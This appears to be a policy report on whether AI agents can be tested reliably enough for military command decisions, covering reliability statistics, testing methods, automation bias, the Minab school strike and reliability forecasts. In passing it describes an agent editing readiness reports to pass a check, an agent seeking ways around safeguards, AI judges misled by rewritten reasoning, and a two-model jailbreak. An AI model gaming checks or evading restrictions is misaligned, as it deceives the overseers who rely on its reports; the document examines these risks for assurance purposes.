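Testing can take impractically long when failures are very rare. In a 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

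They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they cite, a program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the one-in-a-billion standard, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to build several versions of the software and let them vote. This works only if the versions fail independently, and proving that they do would also take more testing than is feasible. AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the assumption of independence looks weak for them too.

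Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in the same year. Suppose testers begin by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, then see 3,000 successes in a row. The chance that the next 3,000 trials all succeed is only about one in two. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

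There is some disagreement about how widely the 1993 argument applies. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at a British defence laboratory, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The 1993 argument concerns failure rates below one in 10 million per hour. A limit of 0.2% per decision is far looser, so the argument doesn't rule out testing for it. It does apply to errors that a government would almost never accept, such as a strike on a hospital. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million error-free trials.

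Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the one-in-a-billion standard would take about 16 months. This exception may not cover a planning agent that makes a few decisions a day, because someone also has to determine whether each decision is right, which can take far longer than producing it. If a panel of officers needed an hour to judge each decision, judging 2,995 of them would take 75 working weeks.

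### Driverless cars and wars

The driverless taxi company Waymo has the kind of evidence that armies lack. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

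So many miles are necessary because serious crashes are rare. Human drivers have 0.21 per million miles, so Waymo's cars would have had to drive 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower.

Even this evidence has limits. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier study from IIHS, an American insurers' research institute, covered about 50 million miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes overall than for human drivers. But in Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison covers city streets.

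Waymo describes these figures as a check after the fact, and uses a separate safety case to judge whether its cars are ready. It needed the safety case because it couldn't collect driverless miles until it had removed the driver. An army would face the same problem with full delegation, and would have much more trouble collecting evidence afterwards.

Driving in Phoenix changes little from week to week, but wars are few and differ in terrain, weapons and enemy. US forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, but all those strikes took place in one campaign against one enemy, so they would be weak evidence of how an agent would do in a naval war in the Pacific.

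Crashes are also easy to count, and police reports provide a human baseline. Planning errors are hard to count, and armies have no comparable baseline for human planners. An enemy would also look for the situations that an agent handles worst, which other drivers don't usually do to a Waymo car.

### What testers take for granted

Even many trials are useful only if the agent behaves in the field as it did in the test. Richard and colleagues examined when that holds. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices, such as metrics, protocols and procedures. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what testers must assume about a system for the result to apply later. They found eight assumptions, in four groups.

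| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent makes up new actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems stay the same | New tools and agents can join after the test |
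| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from the same process | Each step affects the next, and memory carries over |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system | Memory changes behaviour without an update |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text that no tester has seen |
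| Supervisability | A person can follow the system and step in in time | The agent may be too fast or opaque to follow |

Agents that can take open-ended actions are hard to test by sampling. If an agent can assign any of 60 units to any of 40 tasks, there are 2,400 possible single moves and almost three million pairs of moves. Testers normally handle this many possibilities by trying one move of each type. But two moves of the same type can have very different consequences, as the maintenance and screening examples show.

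One of the study's naval scenarios illustrates the problem with memory. An agent keeps track of the ships and aircraft around a task group. When a new officer comes on watch, the agent passes on sensor detections and its own inferences without distinguishing them, so the officer could mistake an earlier guess that a vessel was a fishing boat for an observation. Nobody repeats the tests, because the software version hasn't changed, although its memory has. Freezing the memory would keep the tests valid, but then the agent couldn't carry what it has tracked from one watch to the next.

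In another scenario, a coordinating agent planning a campaign delegates supplies, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each returns a sound plan, but the plans make conflicting assumptions about where the same forces will be and when. Each agent would pass its own test, because the fault appears only when the coordinating agent combines the plans. Officers in a human staff might have noticed the conflict while talking to each other, but the software has replaced those conversations.

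Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which a malicious user got unsafe output 43% of the time by using two AI models together, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often cooperating military agents would fail.

These weaknesses affect the third part of an assurance case, the argument. Suppose the claim is that an agent makes serious errors in fewer than 0.2% of screening decisions, and the evidence is 1,497 error-free trials. The army still needs an argument for why the agent should behave as it did in the trials once it has three weeks of memory and two new data feeds and faces a live enemy. Without that argument, the army has followed its testing procedure but doesn't know how the agent will perform.

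The study may have missed solutions to some of these problems in classified programmes, and public documents contain little about informal practice. The researchers also didn't test any agents, but inferred how agents would break the assumptions. The study is therefore good evidence that current methods leave a gap in the argument, but it can't show how large the gap is. The gap might be small for an agent with little memory and a fixed set of tools, because such an agent might behave in the field much as it did in the test.

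### Narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that public methods can't support a broad claim that an agent is reliable in command and control. They think testers could support some narrower claims as methods mature.

One approach is to claim that an agent is reliable only within a bounded mission. Developers of driverless cars state the roads, weather and speeds that a car can handle, then test it in a sample of those conditions. An army could likewise state that an agent may reschedule supply trucks only well behind the front and only while its data links work. Combat is harder to bound in this way because the enemy can change the conditions.

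Testers also need to judge the whole sequence of actions. An agent might give an acceptable final order after using a false report, or issue the right orders in the wrong sequence. Checking each step by hand is slow, so developers have begun using other AI models as judges.

These judges are not reliable enough to certify an agent. Their verdicts can change when someone rewords the grading instructions without changing the meaning. In one study that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false positive rate by up to 90%. The judges are more useful for picking out cases for people to review.

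Software can enforce some limits directly. For example, the program suggested earlier would hold a screening unit in place until its replacement arrives. That rule is precise enough for a program to check, but an instruction like "protect the main attack" is not. Developers can verify the rules mathematically in advance, so the software only has to run a quick check during the operation.

Such a safeguard could greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose an agent tries to release a screening unit too early in 1% of cases, and the safeguard misses 1% of those attempts. The unit then leaves too early in one case in 10,000. Showing that rate directly would take 29,956 trials. Testing the agent and the safeguard separately for 99% reliability would take 299 trials each, though with somewhat lower confidence in the combined result. This method requires the two to fail independently, which is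 the assumption Butler and Finelli warned about. That assumption could be false for an agent that looks for ways around restrictions.

Testers can also measure how much an agent varies between runs by repeating a scenario with the same model, tools and starting memory and recording how far the actions and results differ. Two staffs could give a planning agent the same problem and get different plans without either having made a mistake. Unless testers know the normal spread, they can't tell whether a later difference means the agent has changed. An average can hide a few situations in which the agent is very erratic, so testers need to report the spread for each type of situation.

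### Evidence that expires

Some evidence can come only from use, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding an agent as a decision the responsible authority has to keep making. In staged fielding, an army gives the agent a narrow job and expands it as results come in. For example, the agent might reschedule trucks for one brigade, then for a division, and later move maintenance units. Success with trucks would be weak evidence that it could handle screening units, so each new kind of decision would need its own tests.

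Each piece of evidence would also have expiry conditions, which might include a new model or tool, or a measured change in behaviour. A named person or office would be responsible for what happened once it expired. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power already use rules of this kind.

Testers can detect a change by keeping a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests. They occasionally give the copy the same live reports as the agent in service and compare their decisions. If the two increasingly disagree, the accumulated memory is probably affecting the decisions of the agent in service. The comparison doesn't show which is right, since the agent in service may have learned something true about the enemy.

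Nobody has established how large a difference should trigger new tests. A monitor that continually updates its definition of normal behaviour can miss a slow decline. Correcting the agent is also difficult. If an officer deletes a false report from the agent's memory, conclusions based on it can survive in summaries or in other agents' memories.

### Simulators, shadow staffs and past battles

Simulators are the only practical way to run thousands of battles. At one minute per simulated battle, 2,995 trials would take about 50 hours. In December 2025 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, recommended that Pentagon test policies require repeated testing throughout development, including with digital twins (detailed computer models of real systems). The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations on testing, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

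Simulated trials can't show how an agent handles situations that the simulator leaves out. Suppose 1% of real situations involve a deception that the simulator doesn't include, and the agent always falls for it. The agent could pass a million simulated trials and still fail in 1% of real cases. More trials would narrow the statistical uncertainty without revealing this error. Testers can look for such omissions by running live exercises and checking whether the simulator predicted the results, but peacetime exercises may leave out the same deception.

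In shadow operation, the agent receives the same live information as a human staff and writes orders that nobody sends. This tests the agent on real reports, with their gaps and contradictions, at little risk to the force. The staff must not see the agent's orders, or their decisions will no longer be an independent comparison.

During shadow operation, events follow the staff's orders. If the agent would have left the screening unit in place and the staff moved it, the agent's next decision starts from a situation it wouldn't have created. Shadow operation therefore tests decisions one at a time and can't show whether the agent could run an operation for a week. The agent's memory also fills up with the results of the staff's decisions. If it took over command, its memory would soon contain the results of its own decisions, a condition the test never covered.

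When the agent and the staff disagree, either could be right. A panel could review only the disagreements, which would save time but miss errors that both made. Shadow operation is also slow. At 20 comparable decisions a day, collecting 2,995 would take 150 days, about four times as long as the campaign against Iran.

Scoring an agent against past battles saves work because the records already exist. But a model's training data may include accounts of a famous battle, so the model could repeat the known result instead of working out what to do. Testers could reduce this problem by using records of unpublished exercises or of operations that took place after the model's training ended. They would also have to remove from the records anything the original commander didn't know at the time.

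Past cases also don't show what would have happened if the commander had chosen differently, so they are better for scoring an agent's predictions than its decisions. For example, testers could ask the agent for the probability that the enemy will cross a river within six hours, then compare many such answers with what happened. Good predictions would be useful evidence that the agent understands a situation, but it could still make bad decisions.

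The three methods partly offset one another's weaknesses. A simulator can test long sequences of decisions, and shadow operation can reveal which real reports the simulator lacks. None of the three methods shows how an enemy would adapt to an agent that actually commanded forces.

### Who would run the tests?

The Pentagon has cut staff at the office that would be a natural choice to oversee such tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number later rose to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists positions totalling 89 before the cut, so the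 initial cut was between about two thirds and three quarters.

Staff told GAO that they now had to oversee more programmes, some in fields they didn't know well. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that could cut an agent's data links. A letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites GAO's finding that staff also lost access to a central store of test data for about two months.

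The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. By February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new equipment. Hegseth has defended faster buying as a way to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". This is a reasonable trade if troops urgently need a weapon and can see when it fails, but it is riskier for an agent whose mistakes may stay hidden. Defense News notes that GAO identified a risk of faulty weapons reaching troops undetected, but no confirmed case.

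Outsiders can also see fewer test results. DOT&E has removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

AI oversight is also short of staff. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the Pentagon office for responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. The department had 378 uses of AI at the time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

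GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These ten selected cases may not be typical, but expiry rules based on an agent's behaviour can't work without such monitoring.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon wants to adopt new models faster. Kane and Chaudhry report that its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and that a new board can waive testing rules not set by law. In May, the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most classified networks from one to eight, but did not expand its capacity to evaluate their models to match. Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation could slow adoption, because operators tend to avoid systems when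 nobody has established how they fail.

To show 99.9% reliability within 30 days, testers would have to run and judge about 100 independent trials a day for each model and find no serious errors. They would have to start again when the next model came out.

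## Could decisions pass to agents before they are reliable enough?

Decisions can pass to an agent even while a person still approves every order, because someone with no time to check a proposal can only accept it or delay it. Something similar may have contributed to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, although the Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October. Existing rules do little to prevent this, because the main US directive is about weapons and no binding agreement between states requires a person to make mission-level decisions.

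### Approval without review

Suppose five officers review proposals to move units. Their staff write ten an hour, so each proposal gets 30 minutes of an officer's time. The army then gives them an agent that produces 600 an hour, which leaves 30 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, the officers can check 60 an hour. Checking all 600 would take 50 officers.

If 2% of the agent's proposals contain a serious error, the officers receive 12 bad ones an hour. The table compares four ways to spend the hour, assuming that a proper check catches 90% of errors, a 30-second look catches 20%, and officers never reject a good proposal.

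| What the officers do | Proposals carried out | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at all 600 for 30 seconds each | 598 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Check 60 at random and approve the rest | 599 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Check the 60 the agent is least sure of and approve the rest | 591 | 8.6 | 3.4 |
| Check 60 at random and hold the rest | 59 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

In the second and third rows, nobody reviews 540 of the proposals. Those decisions are fully delegated, even if an officer clicks "approve" on each one. The last row keeps people in charge but gives up nine tenths of the agent's output, which a commander under attack may not accept. The third row is the best of the fast options, but it assumes that 80% of the errors are among the 60 proposals the agent rates as least certain. Some recent models are no better than older ones at distinguishing their failures from their successes.

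Extra officers would not help if they couldn't redo the agent's analysis. An officer can quickly confirm that the roads are open and the screening unit has fuel, but would have to repeat much of the agent's comparison of alternatives to find out whether the unit should move at all.

Some choices may never reach an officer. Davidovic gives the example of an agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector. It could set its own sub-goals and reorder them when a new radar track appears, without waiting for anyone to revise them.

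Later results might not expose a mistake either. Annett and Giordano warn that commanders may see the effects of an operation through the same data systems that informed the decision. For example, if a database lists a house as a barracks, the damage report may record a destroyed barracks.

Approval rates are a poor test of whether officers are really checking proposals. In the example, officers who catch 90% of the errors would approve 98.2% of proposals, and officers who catch 20% would approve 99.6%. An army could learn more by planting proposals with known errors and counting how many the officers reject. Airport security tests X-ray operators in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags.

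### Evidence on automation bias

Besides time pressure, another problem is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checks. It can appear even when they have the information to catch its mistakes.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured over-reliance on automation. Students monitored a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Students also followed wrong advice from the aid when reliable instruments contradicted it.

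In a larger experiment on a national security task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at spotting its errors.

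Neither experiment tested serving officers, who have more training but also more at stake and less time. The best-known military evidence comes from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three people. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. These accidents show that the bias can lead to deaths, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would affect decisions in a headquarters.

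### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher. The school was on land that had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval compound. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times.

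US target records still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports that a preliminary military inquiry found Central Command officers had set the strike's coordinates using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

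The underlying mistake was therefore human, and it was made years before the war. Accounts differ on what AI added to it. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed the analysts and thought the compound had probably come from a target list the military had built over decades.

Bloomberg reported in September that AI had played a larger role in the Minab school strike, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes's account of that report, Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) lists the other reported failures as outdated intelligence, misclassification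 of the site and compressed timelines.

Both accounts could be right. Maven may have presented an old human error as a current recommendation. It is unknown whether staff would have examined the site more closely without that recommendation, or would have struck it anyway because it was already on the list.

People also appear to have missed chances to catch the error, and those chances had little to do with Maven. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. US doctrine includes an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, and The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. Albergotti notes that reviewers could also have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images.

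Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). That newsletter, which also relies on Bloomberg, reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. If so, they were counting on a check that Palantir didn't consider its job. The newsletter's headline overstates what was known, because the Pentagon had published no such finding and Bloomberg's sources described several causes.

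Claude's part was probably small. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the target.

Retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision at Minab, which is consistent with the Pentagon's position that commanders decide on strikes. No published evidence contradicts him, but that person could still have been subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output too readily.

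Since the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Maven can now recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, but it still can't correct the official database. The new checks might have caught the Minab error, but they also give staff another reason to assume the software has done the checking.

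Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In May, the command's head told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) describes a reported plan to delay publication until after the November midterm elections.

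Without waiting for the report, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. The UN finding is not binding, according to NPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026). At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned more generally that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

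### The case for delegating early

An army might openly choose full delegation before agents are as reliable as its officers. The most common reason is speed. Even Davidovic, who opposes many of these uses, accepts that speed wins wars and that agents can probably choose which sensors to use faster and better than people. But speed justifies more risk only when delay itself does harm, as in missile defence. At Minab, shortened timelines were reportedly one cause of the error.

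Lost communications are a strong reason to delegate decisions to drones, as developers of drones for Ukraine have done for the last part of a flight. The reason is weaker for the movement of crewed units. If jamming cuts a headquarters off from its screening unit, an agent there can't reach the unit either. An agent travelling with the unit could still act, but so could the unit's commander. Lost communications will matter more as a reason to delegate as armies field larger uncrewed forces with no officer nearby.

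Rivals may also delegate decisions to agents first. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy argues that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than imperfect alignment (AI that doesn't fully share its users' aims). Under the earlier cost rule, a faster enemy justifies using a somewhat less reliable agent, because more of the officers' own decisions come too late. The rule doesn't justify copying a rival whose agents make its army worse, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the agents are helping or hurting.

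Albergotti bases the argument on human error. The analysts missed a school that an internet search could have found, and driverless cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, despite some horrific crashes. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the same site, which weakens the first example. Albergotti also concedes that automation could cause deadly errors on a large scale by increasing the number of strikes.

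An army could get much of this benefit without letting agents decide to strike. If an agent found signs of a school at a target, it could block the strike unless an officer overruled it. A wrong block would usually do less harm than a wrong strike, though an enemy would have a reason to make its bases look like schools.

### The case against

Annett and Giordano argue that as systems become more autonomous, authority spreads across designers, commanders and operators, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for the outcome. Palantir's response to Minab illustrates the problem, because the company, the database's managers and the officers who approved the strike can each blame someone else. A government could settle who takes the blame by naming a commander to answer for everything an agent does, but that commander might have had no realistic way to foresee the mistake. Keeping people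 involved doesn't guarantee accountability either. People approved the Minab strike, and nearly eight months later the Pentagon had still not published who was at fault.

Agents could also start a crisis, even if they only move units. If an agent shifts a brigade towards a border to shorten its supply route, the other side may prepare for an attack, and that side's agents may respond within minutes. Models often used nuclear weapons in Payne's simulated crises, but this is weak evidence about agents that only move units. Annett and Giordano add that the risk of escalation grows when commanders act on incomplete data or on data the system generated itself. Armies could reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve any move near a border, but only if that person has time to think about it.

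Davidovic objects that some judgements can't be handed over through instructions. A commander can't list in advance every fact that would make a strike wrong. Supporters of agents can reply that language models don't need such a list, because they interpret plain language and adapt to context. Officers also work from intentions that nobody has fully written down. But a commander who has worked with an officer for years has some idea how that officer will fill the gaps, and testers can't yet provide the same assurance about an agent. Davidovic considers banning these agents from combining battlefield data and managing battles, but rejects a ban as unrealistic and looks for other ways to reduce the risk.

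The case for delegating combat unit movements before the agents are reliable enough therefore depends mostly on what a rival might do, which is the hardest part of the case to verify.

### Rules that keep people involved

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate" human judgment, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

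In early 2026, Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit on the Pentagon's use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that frontier models were not reliable enough to power such weapons, though he accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence.

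The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Defense Secretary Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company challenged in court. Anthropic was arguing mostly about reliability, and the Pentagon mostly about who gets to decide. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed later in the year support its claim about the models of that time, but they don't settle whether a supplier or a government should set the limit.

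Agreements between countries are vaguer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a much broader understanding that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included it. "Involved" could mean anything from a careful review to the 30-second look in the example above.

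That month, governments meeting at the UN in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, according to The Science Diplomat (November 2026), and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower route to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

Of these measures, only the law of armed conflict already binds states, and it mostly governs attacks. Only the Bessent account would clearly cover an agent moving a screening unit, and it has no published text.

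| Measure | Is it binding? | Would it stop an agent from moving a screening unit alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Yes, on states | Probably not; its main limits concern attacks |
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the US Department of Defense, which can waive or change it | Probably not; it concerns weapons |
| Anthropic's exceptions | Only if a contract includes them | Probably not; the relevant one concerns weapons |
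| US and Chinese understanding of 2026 | No | Yes, if it means what Bessent described |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Not yet written | Unlikely; the talks concern weapons |

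## When might the required reliability be reached?

AI agents could become reliable enough to reschedule supply trucks on their own between 2027 and 2029, and to move combat units without a person reviewing each order between 2029 and 2036. For lethal mission-level decisions, a reasonable range is 2030 to 2040, with a substantial chance that agents never become reliable enough. These ranges are wide because they extend a trend that METR has measured only at 50% and 80% success rates, and nobody has measured agents at the rates such decisions need.

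### From 50% to 99%

METR has not measured a 99% time horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so METR expects a 99% horizon to do the same, but it warns that the result would be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to faulty tasks. If two tasks in 100 are impossible because of a mistake, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

Any estimate of the 99% horizon therefore has to come from a curve fitted to lower success rates. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple one, which treats failure like radioactive decay. The agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in human working time. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

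p = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would complete 71% of one-hour tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. Setting p to 0.99 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.99), so the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon is 1/693 of it.

METR's logistic curve gives shorter horizons than Ord's. For GPT-5's August 2025 results, tdo reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply that the log-odds of success rise by 0.565 each time the task length halves. Log-odds are 0 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%, so reaching 99% takes 4.6 / 0.565, or 8.1, halvings. That makes the 99% horizon about 1/280 of the 50% horizon, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/4,800 of it. GPT-5's 99% horizon would have been two minutes on Ord's curve and 29 seconds on METR's.

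Ord's curve is too optimistic for GPT-5. It predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. The curve can match both the 50% and 80% horizons METR measured if the chance of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. This adjusted curve puts the 99% horizon at about 1/575 of the 50% horizon, which is even shorter than METR's curve predicts.

GPT-5's results are also more than a year old, and the conversion is very sensitive to them. If a newer model's 80% horizon were a tenth of its 50% horizon, instead of almost a fifth as for GPT-5, METR's curve would put its 99% horizon at about 1/2,100 of its 50% horizon.

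The October 2026 figures for real work at OpenAI imply horizons of 2 hours 13 minutes at 50% and 16 minutes at 80%. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of eight seconds, about 1/1,000 of the 50% horizon. That result means little, since OpenAI's agents obviously do some longer jobs dependably. It mostly reflects a flaw in the method, which fails when some requests are impossible because success then never approaches 100%, however short the task.

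There is also reason for optimism, because high reliability on short tasks could arrive quite suddenly. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a 99% horizon of 35 minutes on Ord's curve and 9 minutes on METR's. Nine minutes is in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a small improvement could raise an agent's 99% horizon from 2 minutes to 30. If every doubling took 3.6 months, that increase would take 14 months.

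The table applies both curves to the illustrative limits on serious errors given earlier. The last column shows how many months agents would take to go from 50% reliability on tasks of a given length to the required level, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Decision | Reliability needed | Share of 50% horizon, Ord's curve | Share of 50% horizon, METR's curve | Delay after 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
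| Reschedule supply trucks | 93% | 1/10 | 1/24 | 12–16 months |
| Move a maintenance unit | 99% | 1/69 | 1/280 | 22–29 months |
| Move a screening unit | 99.8% | 1/350 | 1/2,000 | 30–40 months |
| Strike a target near civilians | 99.9% | 1/693 | 1/4,800 | 34–44 months |

### Failures that matter less, and more

These conversions are too strict because they count every failure as a serious error, but an agent can also fail by giving up or by producing a plan that obviously doesn't work. If only one failure in ten is serious, an agent can keep its serious errors below 0.2% with a success rate of 98%. On METR's curve, that cuts the delay for the screening unit from 40 months to 25.

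However, a run can pass an automatic check and still contain a serious error. For example, an agent could meet a readiness target by editing the reports.

Agents may reach the required reliability on some tasks with almost no delay. If a program can reliably recognise a good answer, an agent with a 50% chance of success can try seven times and produce at least one good answer 99% of the time. A program can check that each convoy has enough fuel for its route, but it can't tell whether moving the screening unit is the right decision. Retrying doesn't help with that decision, or with tasks that the agent always fails.

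### Working out the dates

METR's trend implies that the best agents' 50% horizon will grow from about 40 hours in November 2026 to 200 hours in July 2027. If it does, the 99% horizon would then be 2.9 hours on Ord's curve or 43 minutes on METR's, and the 99.9% horizon would be 17 minutes on Ord's or 2.5 minutes on METR's. An agent that could finish half of all five-week software projects might still fail one in 100 jobs that take a person less than an hour.

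Predicting when agents will reach a given reliability also requires assuming a task length. Eight hours is a reasonable guess for a combat move, since an agent has to work through the reports as a newcomer would. The table shows when agents would reach 99% and 99.9% reliability on eight-hour software tasks. The earlier date in each pair comes from Ord's curve and the later one from METR's.

| Doubling time | 99% on eight-hour tasks | 99.9% on eight-hour tasks |
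|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months | July to November 2027 | February to August 2028 |
| 3.6 months | January to August 2028 | January to November 2029 |
| 4.9 months | June 2028 to April 2029 | October 2029 to December 2030 |
| 7 months | February 2029 to April 2030 | January 2031 to August 2032 |

The top three rows use the central estimate and the interval in METR's November update. The bottom row uses the long-run pace since 2019 that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A return to that pace would be a sharp slowdown, but it is possible if recent gains came from methods that companies can't keep scaling up.

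Each doubling or halving of the task length moves the dates by one doubling time. For one-hour tasks at the central pace, agents would reach 99% reliability between February and September 2027. If today's horizons were all wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the dates would move by only about four months. The pace matters much more than either, because small differences in it add up over seven to ten doublings.

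The pace could also increase if AI speeds up AI research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, then on METR's curve agents would reach 99.9% reliability on eight-hour tasks in October 2028, about a year earlier than at a constant pace.

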